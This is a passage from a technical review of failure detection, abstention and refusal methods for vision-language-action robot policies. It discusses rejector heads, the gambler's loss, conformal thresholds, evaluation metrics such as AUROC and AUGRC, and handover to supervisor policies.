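Huang and colleagues define the first quarter by each episode's own length, which makes elapsed time a confounder again. If a successful episode ends after 200 steps and a failed one runs to a limit of 500, their first quarters end at steps 50 and 125. A score that rises with time will be higher for the failure even if nothing has gone wrong yet. ActProbe takes elapsed time as an input, and SAFE's running total grows with time, so this could inflate both results.

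A head can also use both kinds of input. *VLA-Scope* (2026) feeds action features, a compressed summary of the hidden features, and a predicted category of scene change into one logistic regression. The model is linear, so an engineer can see how much each input contributed to a prediction.

### The cost of collecting failures

Training one of these heads takes minutes at most, but collecting the episodes takes far longer. SAFE used 390 successful and 390 failed episodes for its real-robot test. For π0 on a real robot, SAFECAST used 148 episodes, 102 of them failures, for training and setting the threshold. Each failure can damage the robot or its surroundings, and someone has to reset the scene afterwards. The better the policy, the more episodes it takes to collect the same number of failures. At a 95% success rate, collecting 100 failures takes about 2,000 episodes.

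Simulation can supply some of the episodes needed to train a rejector head. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a head entirely on simulated LIBERO episodes and used real episodes only to set its threshold. This head worked better than one trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real episodes.

### VLAConf

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for failure examples by splitting training into two stages. The first stage uses only the successful demonstrations that the policy was trained on. It uses the frozen policy's features and the robot's own position to estimate how often those demonstrations contain a situation like the current one.

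To do this without storing and counting situations, VLAConf assigns a random list of 64 values, each 1 or −1, to every step of every demonstration. A small network learns to predict the list from the features. If a situation occurs once, the network can learn its list exactly, and the average squared prediction is 1. If it occurs 100 times with 100 different lists, the best prediction is their average. The random signs mostly cancel, so the average squared prediction is about 1/100. The score is therefore high for rare situations and low for common ones.

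The network also receives the current time step, because the same situation can be normal at one point and alarming at another. For example, an open gripper is expected before a grasp but not after the robot should have lifted the object.

The second stage converts the score into a probability of success using labeled episodes, including failures. It fits only the two parameters of a Platt scaling function, so 50 episodes per LIBERO suite were enough. Because Platt scaling preserves the ranking, the failures affect the probabilities but not which episodes look riskiest. The ranking depends on the assumption that situations are safer when they appear more often in successful demonstrations.

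On three LIBERO suites with π0.5, VLAConf had an AUROC of 0.88 halfway through the episode, compared with 0.73 for a logistic regression trained on the same policy's features and the labeled episodes. But "halfway" means half the time to success in a successful episode and half the time limit in a failed one. Failed episodes are therefore scored at a later time step, which few demonstrations reach, and VLAConf receives the step number as an input.

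Two other results suggest that the step number accounts for much of the advantage. Without it, the Brier score rose from 0.067 to 0.088, about the same as a constant forecast. Before the robot moved, when every episode is at the same step, VLAConf scored 0.082, compared with about 0.079 for constant forecasts equal to each suite's success rate.

The real-robot results are also weak. Huang and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Always predicting each task's observed success rate would give scores of 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250, which are slightly better on all three tasks.

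### Handing over to an expert

VLAConf's most practical test measured whether its score could improve a robot's success rate. In each of 300 episodes from LIBERO's Goal suite, the robot could hand over once to a stronger policy, which acted for up to four chunks before returning control. The robot's own policy, π0.5, succeeded in 88.7% of episodes without help, and the stronger policy succeeded in 97.7% when it did the whole task.

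The comparison included a timer that hands over control at a preset point in any episode still running, and a method that picks episodes at random. DeepSVDD learns a compact region around the features of successful demonstrations and measures the distance from that region's center. The table gives success rates, with the actual share of assisted episodes in parentheses for the timer and the random method.

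| Trigger | About 10% of episodes assisted | About 20% | About 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAConf | 94.7% | 94.3% | 92.0% |
| DeepSVDD | 93.0% | 92.3% | 90.7% |
| Timer | 91.0% (9%) | 92.7% (22%) | 94.0% (27%) |
| Random | 89.7% (9%) | 90.3% (18%) | 89.0% (28%) |

With VLAConf, helping in a tenth of episodes raised the success rate by six percentage points, or about 18 more successes out of 300. Helping more often did not raise it further, and helping in every episode gave only 92.3%. A brief handover may sometimes disrupt an attempt that was going well, although each success rate is uncertain by about three points.

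The test was also easier than real use, because Huang and colleagues chose which episodes to assist by ranking complete, unassisted episodes by their highest risk score. A robot in operation would need a threshold set in advance and would have only the scores up to that point in the episode. The timer requires no hindsight, hidden features or recorded failures, and at the highest rate of assistance it did at least as well as VLAConf.

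## Can the gambler's loss give a policy an option to decline?

A rejector head evaluates a finished policy from the outside, whereas the gambler's loss would build the option to abstain into the policy's own output. In a classifier, the loss adds an abstention class whose probability r is the share of the bet held in reserve. The ideal model sets r to 1 when no class has a probability above 1/o, where o is the payoff for a winning bet. For a robot policy, the bet could be on each action token, on a continuous action, or on the success of the episode. These three versions are constructions based on the definition of the loss, and their numbers come from worked examples, not robot experiments.

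### An abstention token for each action dimension

OpenVLA chooses one of 256 bins for each dimension of an action, so the simplest change is to add a 257th token that means "abstain". Suppose the payoff is 4, and the demonstrations put a probability of 0.2 on each of five neighboring bins. No bin has a probability above 1/4, so the ideal policy abstains completely. But the five bins together cover only 2% of the dimension's range, so the right movement is well determined.

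A higher payoff fixes this case but not others. The table shows the ideal reserve for two payoffs.

| What the demonstrations show | Reserve with o = 4 | Reserve with o = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One route, spread evenly over 5 neighboring bins | 1 | 0 |
| One route, spread evenly over 12 neighboring bins | 1 | 0 |
| Two good routes, each spread evenly over 12 bins | 1 | 1 |
| One memorized movement, with 0.99 on a single bin | 0.01 | 0.01 |

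When the probability is spread evenly over n bins, the ideal policy reserves everything if the payoff o is below n and nothing if o is above n. The payoff therefore sets how many bins can be plausible before the policy reserves everything, regardless of how far apart the bins are. The memorized movement gets almost no reserve, even if someone has since moved a mug into its path.

Wider bins would help with the first row. With 32 bins instead of 256, the five old bins fall into one or two new ones, and the ideal reserve drops to zero. But the robot loses precision. If a dimension's range is 5 centimeters, each bin grows from 0.2 to 1.6 millimeters. An engineer could avoid this by using the narrow bins to choose the action and summing their probabilities in groups only to compute the gambler's loss.

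Smoothed targets are another possible remedy, but the usual kind makes the problem worse. Label smoothing gives part of the credit for each demonstrated bin to its neighbors. If it spreads the credit evenly over five bins, the highest target is 0.2 even when every demonstrator chose the same bin, and with a payoff of 4 the policy always abstains. The smoothing has to go inside the logarithm, so that a bet also wins if it lands near the demonstrated bin y:

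$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\left(\sum_{|j-y|\le 2} p_j + \frac{r}{o}\right)$$

In the first row of the table, a bet on the middle bin now always wins, so the ideal reserve is zero. But this loss doesn't reward picking the exact bin, so the policy would still need an ordinary loss to learn which action to choose.

It is also unclear what the robot should do if one dimension abstains while the other six act. The motors need a command for every dimension, and "no movement" is also a command. If the vertical dimension abstains while the horizontal ones continue, the gripper could sweep sideways into a glass it was supposed to approach from above. If the gripper dimension abstains, the robot should probably repeat its last gripper command, since opening the gripper could drop the object. The fallback in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* repeats the last gripper command and stops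 the arm.

A cautious rule would use the fallback for the whole action whenever any dimension abstains. But if each of the seven dimensions abstains 5% of the time, independently of the others, this rule would use the fallback for about 30% of actions.

A single reserve for the whole action avoids partial abstention, but it makes every combination of seven bins a separate class. If the policy spreads probability evenly over five bins in each dimension, each combination has a probability of 1 in 78,125, so the payoff must exceed 78,125 for the robot to move. With two bins per dimension, any payoff above 128 is enough, so no single payoff suits both precise and loose movements.

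### A reserve that pays a density

For a continuous action A, the class probability becomes a density p(A), and the reserve pays a fixed reference density c:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big((1-r)\,p(A) + r\,c\big)$$

By the same argument as for classes, the ideal policy reserves everything when the density of the demonstrations never exceeds c. Suppose c is 0.05 per millimeter. If the demonstrated positions around one route follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 millimeters, the highest density is about 0.08, so the policy bets. If the demonstrators split evenly between two separate routes with that same spread, the highest density is about 0.04, so the policy abstains even though both routes are good.

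Choosing c is even harder for an action chunk. If a chunk has 350 independent numbers and the spread of each grows by 10%, the peak density falls by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁴. A small change in how consistently people demonstrate a task could therefore switch the policy from betting everything to reserving everything.

A better reference might be the action density from a second policy that is not given the instruction, multiplied by a constant k. The first policy would then bet only if the instruction made some action more than k times as likely. The ratio of the two densities does not depend on the units of the action, but it measures how much the instruction affects the choice of action, not whether the action will work.

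Both versions need the density p(A), which diffusion and flow policies do not learn directly. The gambler's loss takes the logarithm of a sum that includes this density, so it cannot be split into the velocity errors that flow matching minimizes. An engineer would have to calculate the density of every training action, which requires a computationally intensive divergence integral, and then differentiate through the calculation. A policy that outputs a mixture of normal distributions has a density formula and could use the loss directly. Liu and colleagues expected that regression could be recast as a general portfolio problem, but left this to future work.

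One could instead keep the flow-matching loss and let the policy abstain for a fixed penalty. The ideal policy would then abstain wherever its expected squared error exceeds the penalty. This has the same flaw as SelectiveNet's objective, because the error is high wherever demonstrators chose different routes.

### A bet on the outcome

The third version has one bet, that the episode will succeed. The policy bets 1 − r and keeps r. If the probability of success is s, the ideal reserve follows the same formula as in a classifier:

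$$r = \frac{o(1-s)}{o-1} \quad\text{if } s > \frac{1}{o}, \qquad r = 1 \text{ otherwise}$$

With o = 1.25, the policy reserves everything when the probability of success is below 80%. The reserve falls to 0.5 at 90% and 0.25 at 95%. As in a classifier, the reserve is only a rescaled probability, so a threshold on it works like a threshold on the estimated probability of success. For a policy that is already trained, using the gambler's loss amounts to training a rejector head with a different loss.

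Singh and colleagues provide evidence for predicting outcomes instead of using the policy's own confidence. The absolute rank correlation with actual force violations was 0.38 for their learned predictor of excessive force, 0.05 for the policy's confidence, and 0.01 for the disagreement among its candidate actions. The last two scores did poorly partly because the candidates were made by adding random noise to one action, so the scores mostly reflected the amount of noise. When the candidates came from sampling tokens instead, the correlation was 0.25 for the policy's confidence and 0.40 for the predictor.

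Training the policy itself on this bet would require reinforcement learning, because its actions affect whether it wins. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), the closest published work, adds an abstention action to language-model reasoning. Choosing that action stops the text and earns a fixed reward between 0 and 1. The developer can adjust how often the model abstains by changing this reward.

Applied to a robot, the same idea leads to a different rule from a threshold on the current probability of success, because the robot can abstain later. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0 and abstaining earns 0.8. Before reaching for a glass, the robot has a 60% chance of success, so under a threshold rule it would abstain. But suppose moving closer would show that the chance is either 95% or 25%, each equally likely. The robot could then continue at 95% and abstain at 25%, for an expected reward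 of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.875, which is more than the 0.8 for abstaining immediately. It should therefore move closer first, provided that abstaining later is still safe. If the robot would be holding a full glass by then, the later reward for abstaining should be lower.

### Policies trained to refuse instructions

Developers have taught VLAs to decline more directly, by labeling some training examples as refusals. *Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh et al., 2025) did this for instructions that refer to missing objects, using 800 simulated episodes for each task. About 65% of the episodes contained a plausible mistake at a tenth of their steps, such as a request to close a safe when the scene has a jar. The correct response was to point out the mistake and suggest the jar. About another 20% contained absurd requests, such as opening an elephant, which the model had to refuse. The training loss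 was ordinary cross-entropy on the text and action tokens.

Over nine tasks with 25 test episodes each, the model caught every plausible mistake and an average of about 96% of the absurd requests, while the original model caught none. The false refusal rate is not reported separately, but false refusals would count as failures on valid instructions, where the model succeeded 42.7% of the time, compared with 38.7% for the original model. These detection rates come from the preprint. In the abstract of the published version, Hsieh and colleagues report a 58.9% improvement in detection, down from 97.6% in the preprint.

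*RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a diffusion policy an abstention token. A vision-language model reads the instruction and outputs either an "act" token, whose internal representation guides the diffusion policy, or a "reject" token, which becomes a vector of zeros that stops the policy. The decision applies to the whole instruction, so the policy cannot abstain on one dimension alone. Making the decision does not require an action density. The training data included 14,253 defective instructions, many made by changing a word, for example from "push the blue block" to "push the orange block" in a scene without an orange block.

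Each test sequence began with a defective instruction, followed by five valid tasks in unfamiliar wording. RationalVLA completed an average of 2.26 of the five, compared with 1.30 for the same kind of diffusion policy with GPT-4o screening its instructions. Most of the lead came from RationalVLA's better understanding of the valid instructions. Without the defective instruction, the averages were 2.48 and 1.42, so the defective instruction lowered RationalVLA's average by 0.22 tasks and the screened policy's by only 0.12.

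Task completion and failure rates measure refusal only indirectly. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) found that VLAs given a false premise often kept approaching the original target and then failed. Counting those failures as refusals would make the policies look much safer than they are.

### Why refusal labels differ from a bet

With refusal labels, someone has to decide in advance which inputs the robot should decline. Under cross-entropy, the ideal probability of refusing is the share of refusals among training examples with the same input. Suppose a policy fails 60% of the time when it tries to hang a mug on a hook, but every example of that task is labeled with a normal action. The ideal refusal probability is then zero. With a bet on the outcome, the policy would abstain at any payoff below 2.5, because its probability of success is 0.4.

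The gambler's loss needs no labels for when to abstain. If applied to action tokens, it could train on ordinary demonstrations, and the reserve would grow wherever the demonstrated action is hard to predict. Betting on outcomes instead requires records of success and failure. Neither version teaches the policy how to handle a kind of instruction missing from its data, such as a request for an absent object. Refusal examples can teach this directly, but only for the kinds of input they include.

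Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) illustrate this limit in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*. They first gave six policies an empty instruction, and each policy moved the robot in all 200 of its episodes. They then fine-tuned one of the models, GR00T N1.7, after replacing 15% of the instructions with empty, vague or random text and changing the robot's target for those examples to holding still. The comparison policy had the same training without these replacements. An episode counts as "still" if the arm touches nothing, completes no task and stays within 5 centimeters of its starting position.

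| | Comparison policy | Training run 1 | Training run 2 | Training run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still when given no real task | 0% | 88–100% | 1–57% | 25–81% |
| Still when asked for an absent object | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success on valid instructions | 92.5% | 95.0% | 91.5% | 94.0% |

The ranges cover different kinds of input. All three fine-tuned policies almost always avoided touching anything when given no real task, but in two of them small movements often added up to more than 5 centimeters. When asked for an absent object, the policies completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes, about as often as the comparison policy. They had learned to recognize text that does not look like an instruction, which is much easier than checking whether the robot can carry out a request in the current scene.

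Jang and colleagues also tested a gate that needs no refusal training. It compares the first action chunk for the given instruction with the first chunk for an empty instruction, and holds the robot still if they differ by no more than sampling noise. In five of the six policies, the gate stopped at least 96% of episodes without a real task and at most 5% of those with valid instructions. With π0.5, it stopped 22% of episodes with valid instructions and let through 34% of those with the instruction "xxx".

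Refusal training is similarly narrow in models that only process images and text. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained a model to reject false questions about valid images, and its error rate on valid questions about invalid images rose from 45% to 74%. However, training on suitable pairs of examples can make refusals both frequent and selective. An image editor in *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), trained on matched feasible and infeasible requests, refused 93.0% of infeasible requests and only 0.8% of feasible ones.

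Close pairs are also hard for robots. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) matched dangerous tasks with safe ones that need the same movements, such as inserting an object into a power socket or into a harmless slot. They mixed equal numbers of safe demonstrations and automatically generated refusals, in which the robot approaches the workspace and then returns to its starting position. When the safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike, the policies relied on superficial patterns.

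A policy may also need to decline a task that is already underway. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, an OpenVLA-OFT policy trained to hold its position took over partway through a prohibited task. It dropped nothing and completed the task in 1.3% of episodes, compared with 99.7% for the original policy. A version trained to return to its starting position, based on the HazardArena method, completed the task in 11.6% of episodes and had physical incidents, such as drops, in 4.1%.

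The holding policy still succeeded at 96.9% of permitted tasks in the Spatial suite and 93.1% in the Object suite, each within about two percentage points of the original. To keep this performance, it also had to be trained on ordinary demonstrations of the permitted tasks. Without them, its success on those tasks fell to zero because it had learned to hold still whatever the instruction.

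## How should these scores be tested on robots?

Most robot studies report what share of failures a detector flags and what share of successes it leaves unflagged, while classifier studies report coverage and selective risk. Both pairs describe the same decisions to accept or stop, but a guarantee on one pair does not apply to the other.

### Setting a threshold from successful episodes

The conformal method needs only successful episodes. An engineer runs the policy, collects M successes and records the highest risk score in each one. To keep the false alarm rate at or below α, the engineer sets the threshold at the k-th smallest of these M maxima, where

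$$k=\lceil (M+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

With 50 successes and α = 5%, k is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest maximum. The detector raises an alarm the first time a score exceeds this threshold.

If a new successful episode comes from the same conditions as the other 50, its maximum is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 51 among them. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks first or second, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. This is true for any score. Using the maximum is important because a robot makes many decisions per episode. If each of 40 decisions had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 87% of successful episodes would have at least one.

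Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 successful runs for calibration. Researchers used ten to calibrate STAC and FIPER on real robots. With ten, the threshold for a 5% guarantee would be the 11th-smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the strictest guarantee available is 1/11, or about 9%, with the threshold at the highest score. Some studies use an ordinary percentile of the calibration scores without correcting for small samples. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) does this and treats the resulting false alarm rate as approximate.

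Even the corrected guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. About 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), none of ten successes will score in the top 20% of what the policy normally produces, and the threshold will then flag more than 20% of later successes. If the threshold is instead set at the second-highest of the maximum scores from 50 successes, there is only about a 3% chance that it will flag more than 10% of later successes.

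A constant threshold is a poor fit for scores that grow during an episode, such as STAC's running total. *Foresight* (2026) uses a threshold that changes with time:

$$\delta_t=\mu_t+\hat q\,\sigma_t$$

Here μ_t is the average score of successful episodes at step t, and σ_t measures how much those scores vary. For each calibration episode, the method finds the largest value of (score − μ_t)/σ_t. It then ranks these values and uses the ranking to set q̂. Suppose μ_t is 2 and σ_t is 0.5 early on, and they rise to 6 and 2 near the end. If q̂ is 2, the threshold rises from 3 to 10. An early score of 4 would set off an alarm, but a constant threshold of 10 would miss it.

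All of this assumes that new episodes resemble the calibration episodes. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that data from working robots is correlated over time, and that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behavior shift it further from the calibration data. The guaranteed false alarm rate then no longer strictly holds.

The guarantee also limits only false alarms, not missed failures. A detector with random risk scores would still meet it, but would flag failures no more often than successes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) notes that a guarantee on catching failures would require failed episodes for calibration.

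*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates in this opposite direction. A world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, estimates whether a robot's next action chunk will spill a bottle. The alarm threshold is set using chunks that did cause spills, which limits the share of such chunks that go undetected. After an alarm, a fallback controller takes over. This method does not limit false alarms, and it requires collecting examples of spills.

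### Limiting the failure rate among accepted cases

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv bound a different quantity, the error rate among the cases the model accepts. Their procedure needs labeled examples, including errors. The user chooses a maximum error rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails.

The procedure sorts m labeled examples by confidence and searches for a threshold that accepts as many as possible, halving the range of candidates each time. If a threshold accepts n examples with e errors, the procedure finds the risk b that solves

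$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{\lceil\log_2 m\rceil}$$

The left side is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. The bound is therefore the error rate at which so few errors would be very unlikely. Dividing δ by the number of search steps accounts for the procedure trying several thresholds.

The bound is tight when there are many labeled images. Geifman and El-Yaniv set a maximum risk of 2% on CIFAR-10, with δ = 0.001 and about 5,000 labeled images. The classifier answered 85% of the test images and got 1.5% of those wrong.

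Robot experiments are much smaller. Suppose an engineer has 128 labeled episodes, so the search takes seven steps, and sets δ to 5%. If a threshold accepts 100 episodes and none failed, the bound on the failure rate is 4.8%. If five of the 100 failed, the bound is about 13%. To promise a failure rate below 5%, the engineer would need about 100 accepted episodes with no failures.

This guarantee also depends on how often the policy fails. If the robot moves to a building where failures are twice as common, the failure rate among accepted episodes will probably rise above the bound. The conformal limit on false alarms can still hold after such a move if successful episodes look the same as before.

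### Converting alarm rates into coverage and risk

Suppose a policy succeeds in a share s of episodes, and a detector flags a share F of the failures and leaves a share U of the successes unflagged. If an episode counts as accepted when no alarm occurs, then

$$\text{coverage}=sU+(1-s)(1-F)\qquad\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{(1-s)(1-F)}{\text{coverage}}$$

The table applies a detector with F = 70% and U = 80% to 100 episodes from each of two policies.

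| | Policy with 60 successes | Policy with 95 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 48 | 76 |
| Failures accepted | 12 | 1.5 |
| Coverage | 60% | 77.5% |
| Selective risk | 20%, down from 40% | 1.9%, down from 5% |
| Share of alarms that are real failures | 70% | 16% |

Balanced accuracy is 75% in both columns, but with the better policy five of every six alarms would be false, so the detector would be much more annoying to use.

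Detectors with similar balanced accuracies can also behave very differently on the same policy. In the real-robot test by Römer and colleagues, the balanced accuracies of the ensemble score VFD and the image-familiarity score logpZO were three points apart. If 60 of 100 episodes would succeed, their alarm rates imply 68% coverage and 23% risk for VFD, and 33% coverage and 12% risk for logpZO. Which score is better depends on whether an interruption or a failure is more harmful.

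### Late alarms and unsafe stops

The conversion counts every flagged failure as avoided, even if the alarm comes two seconds after the robot drops a glass. In the column with 60 successes, the detector flags 28 of the 40 failures. If half of those alarms came after the damage, 26 episodes would end in damage, rather than 12.

Stopping can also cause an accident, which matters most for good policies. If the policy succeeds in 95 of 100 episodes, the detector stops the robot 22.5 times and can prevent at most 3.5 failures. If half of the correct alarms came too late, it would prevent 1.75. If one in ten of the other 19 stops caused an accident, it would cause about two. The robot would then be slightly safer without the detector, even though selective risk fell from 5% to 1.9%.

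Francis-Meretzki and colleagues propose stopping an episode early when its predicted probability of success is low, to avoid damage to the robot and its surroundings. Their conformal threshold limits how often this stops an episode that would have succeeded, but it does not ensure that the robot stops in time or that stopping is safe.

Many studies report the average time of the alarm, but this is misleading on its own because it usually covers only the failures that the detector caught. A detector has an excellent average if it flags one obvious failure immediately and misses 39 others, or if it raises an alarm at the start of every episode. Römer and colleagues therefore also report a timestep-wise accuracy, which gives less credit for later alarms. It equals balanced accuracy only if all correct alarms come at the first step.

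An early alarm is still too late if it comes after the damage. A better test would record when the damage occurs, carry out the fallback, and compare the harm with and without the detector.

### What AUROC and AURC can hide

Good results at one threshold can come from a lucky choice, so researchers also use measures that cover all thresholds, usually AUROC for robots. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) points out that comparing methods by AUROC can be unfair when a method changes the model as well as the score, because each model then has its own set of failures.

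For example, suppose a policy fails in 5 of 100 episodes, and its confidence score has an AUROC of 0.6. An engineer retrains the policy to improve the score, but the new policy also freezes in 20 episodes that used to succeed. These failures are so obvious that the score ranks all of them as riskier than any success. If nothing else changes, the AUROC rises to (5 × 0.6 + 20 × 1)/25 = 0.92, although the policy now fails five times as often.

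Jaeger and colleagues found a milder case in image classifiers. ConfidNet, a separately trained confidence score, had a higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than softmax response averaged over Monte Carlo dropout passes. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout method had the lower (better) AURC on both datasets. They recommend AURC because it reflects both how well a method prevents failures and how well it detects them.

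Traub and colleagues later found that AURC can also favor the wrong method. On CIFAR-10, they compared the reserve from the gambler's loss with the entropy of dropout predictions. The gambler-trained network was more accurate and its reserve gave the better ranking, but AURC favored dropout. The cause was a few of the gambler-trained network's 446 errors, which it made with high confidence on images with ambiguous or incorrect labels.

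Their alternative, which divides accepted errors by all inputs, is called AUGRC. It follows directly from the AUROC and the success rate a:

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

A lower AUGRC is better, and improving either the policy or the ranking always lowers it. In the example of the policy that learned to freeze, AUGRC rises from 0.020 to 0.046, as it should, because the retrained system is worse. AUGRC alone can't show which part of a system improved, so a robot study should also report the success rate and the AUROC.

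*Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence* (Koul, Phielipp and Fern, 2022) uses risk-coverage curves for a different sequential decision-making problem, predicting which of two policies would earn more reward. It also measures how many different coverage levels a score can produce. This matters for monitors that output only "ok" or "failure", like the vision-language model in Sentinel, because a user who wants fewer false alarms has no threshold to adjust.

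The definition of failure also matters. Jaeger and colleagues criticize tests that judge a score by how well it separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, when its stated purpose is to find the classifier's mistakes. When they tested scores on actual mistakes, across corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes, no published method consistently beat softmax response. The equivalent error for robots is to reward a detector for flagging a new tablecloth when the policy can still do the task.

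Rounding can also distort a comparison. Jaeger and colleagues found that softmax response for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with 32-bit and 0.69 with 16-bit. At low precision, many top probabilities round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked against each other. Large robot policies often run in 16-bit arithmetic, so tests of token probabilities should compute the softmax at higher precision.

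### Does handing over help?

In October 2026, Keller and colleagues published one of the more careful tests of confidence scores for robots. Their score, the kernel variance, rises as a scene's features move away from those of the training demonstrations. They tested two versions on SmolVLA. The backbone head uses features from the policy's vision-language model, and the decoder head uses features from the part that generates actions, taken near the end of generation. Fitting either version requires a pass over the training observations and a matrix calculation, but no record of successes or failures.

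Both heads did about as well as VFD at predicting success on the LIBERO-Long tasks and at choosing new demonstrations. The rank correlation with success, with the sign reversed, was 0.77 for the backbone head, 0.75 for the decoder head and 0.75 for VFD. The policy's final success rate was 65.7% with the backbone head, 61.8% with the decoder head and 61.9% with VFD. The heads never requested the same demonstration twice, because a scene's variance drops once its demonstration is in the training data. About six of VFD's 75 requests were for demonstrations the policy already had, which may explain part of the difference in success rates.

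Both heads needed much less computation than VFD. Scoring 500 starting positions took 0.8 GPU-minutes with the backbone head, 8.9 with the decoder head and 38.8 with VFD. Over the 15 rounds of collecting demonstrations, the backbone head added about 15 GPU-minutes in total, while VFD added about 15 GPU-hours, mostly for training the second policy.

The study also tested whether the robot could use a score to decide when to call for help. It handed the starting positions where its policy was most uncertain to a supervisor, a policy of the same design trained on demonstrations of every task. The supervisor ran the whole episode, whereas in VLAConf's test a stronger policy took over partway through. The supervisor succeeded about 80% of the time, while the robot's own policy succeeded 24% of the time at first and about 50% after ten rounds of extra demonstrations.

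If the supervisor can also fail, a good score has to predict how much handing over control would raise the chance of success, rather than only how likely the robot's policy is to fail. When the robot's policy and the supervisor both almost always fail from a position, handing over gains almost nothing. When the robot's policy succeeds 20% of the time and the supervisor 80%, handing over adds an average of 0.6 successes per attempt.

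Keller and colleagues varied the share of positions handed over from none to all and calculated the average gain over choosing positions at random. They divided this by the gain from a ranking that used the observed results of both policies, so a score of 0 is no better than chance and 1 matches the hindsight ranking. The table's last column shows the share of positions the robot could keep while overall success stayed within two percentage points of the supervisor handling every position.

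| Ranking | Gain across all tasks | Gain within a task, after ten rounds | Share the robot could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone head | 0.50 | 0.05 | 26% |
| Decoder head | 0.51 | 0.11 | 30% |
| VFD | 0.48 | 0.07 | 21% |
| Generative uncertainty (GU) | 0.42 | 0.06 | 19% |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.52 | 0 | 32% |

Across all tasks, counting demonstrations worked at least as well as every uncertainty score, as it did in the test of predicting task success. Before the extra demonstrations, differences between tasks accounted for 71% to 76% of the variation in outcomes, and repeatable differences between starting positions within a task accounted for only 3% to 7%. A score can therefore do well on LIBERO's standard scenes mostly by telling tasks apart, rather than by recognizing a difficult situation within a task.

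After ten rounds, the share due to starting positions rose to 20–25%, but the scores still ranked those positions poorly. The decoder head separated failures from successes within a task with an AUROC of 0.61, and the backbone head with 0.57. Luck also limits what any score can achieve. The researchers ranked positions by how much better the supervisor did in one trial, then tested that ranking on two other trials. The ranking's gain within a task was only 0.27.

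Keller and colleagues altered the inputs within each task to create differences that matter, and used a new supervisor trained with the same kinds of alterations. Both policies succeeded in 79% of ordinary episodes, but the supervisor succeeded in 71% of altered ones, compared with 58% for the other policy. The supervisor's advantage was largest when the wrist camera was blacked out (50% compared with 0%) and when the instructions were heavily reworded (58% compared with 13%). Within a task, the gain from handing over was now 0.46 for the decoder head and 0.40 for both the backbone head and VFD.

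The scores were therefore useful within a task when the differences were visible and the supervisor could handle them. Some alterations met only one of these conditions. Mild image noise raised the uncertainty of the wrist-camera features without reducing success. When the target object was mostly hidden, the supervisor did 9 percentage points worse than the robot's own policy.

The separate heads for individual inputs detected some changes that the main scores mostly missed. When the reported gripper position was wrong by 3 centimeters, the position head detected every case, while the AUROCs of VFD and the two main heads ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. But the separate heads miss unfamiliar combinations of familiar inputs. When the instruction came from another task and named objects that weren't in the scene, each input was familiar on its own, so the heads that read the raw inputs did no better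 than chance. The decoder head had an AUROC of 1.00 on this test, and VFD had 0.97.

Keller and colleagues recommend that future studies include the number of demonstrations as a baseline, repeat each starting position several times, and report within-task results separately. They tested one policy in simulation and made every handover decision before the robot moved. They did not measure how early in an episode the scores could signal a failure, or how many false alarms there would be.

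### Choosing between acting, asking and handing over

An unsure robot can ask a question or hand over control instead of just stopping. A short question is enough if it doesn't know which of two bins the user means, but a person has to take over if it can't put the cup in either bin. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system called uncertainty-aware policy steering that distinguishes these cases.

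The system samples ten plans from a diffusion policy. A world model predicts the camera images that each plan would produce, and a vision-language model describes the predicted results in words. After the system merges duplicate descriptions, a vision-language model estimates the probability that each one matches the user's request, with "none of the above" as an extra option. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a conformal threshold. The table shows an example with an illustrative threshold of 0.3.

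| Request | Block misses the holes | Left hole | Right hole | None of the above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Back left corner" | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Act |
| "My dominant-hand side" | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.15 | Ask which hole |
| "Front left hole", which the policy cannot reach | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.87 | Ask a person to take over |

To set the threshold, Yuan and colleagues labeled the correct options in 80 calibration episodes and recorded the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct option in each episode. They then chose a threshold using the same kind of ranking as for false alarms. If the descriptions match what the plans would really do, all correct options in a new episode are guaranteed to be above the threshold with a probability of at least 85%.

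This guarantee does not prevent unnecessary questions, because a robot that always kept every option would satisfy it and ask about everything. A test therefore has to measure how often the robot asks as well as how often it keeps the right options. When the vision-language model reasoned step by step before giving its probabilities, the robot often asked in nearly every episode. Yuan and colleagues reduced how often the robot asked by having the model first list what the user might mean and then judge the options under each meaning.

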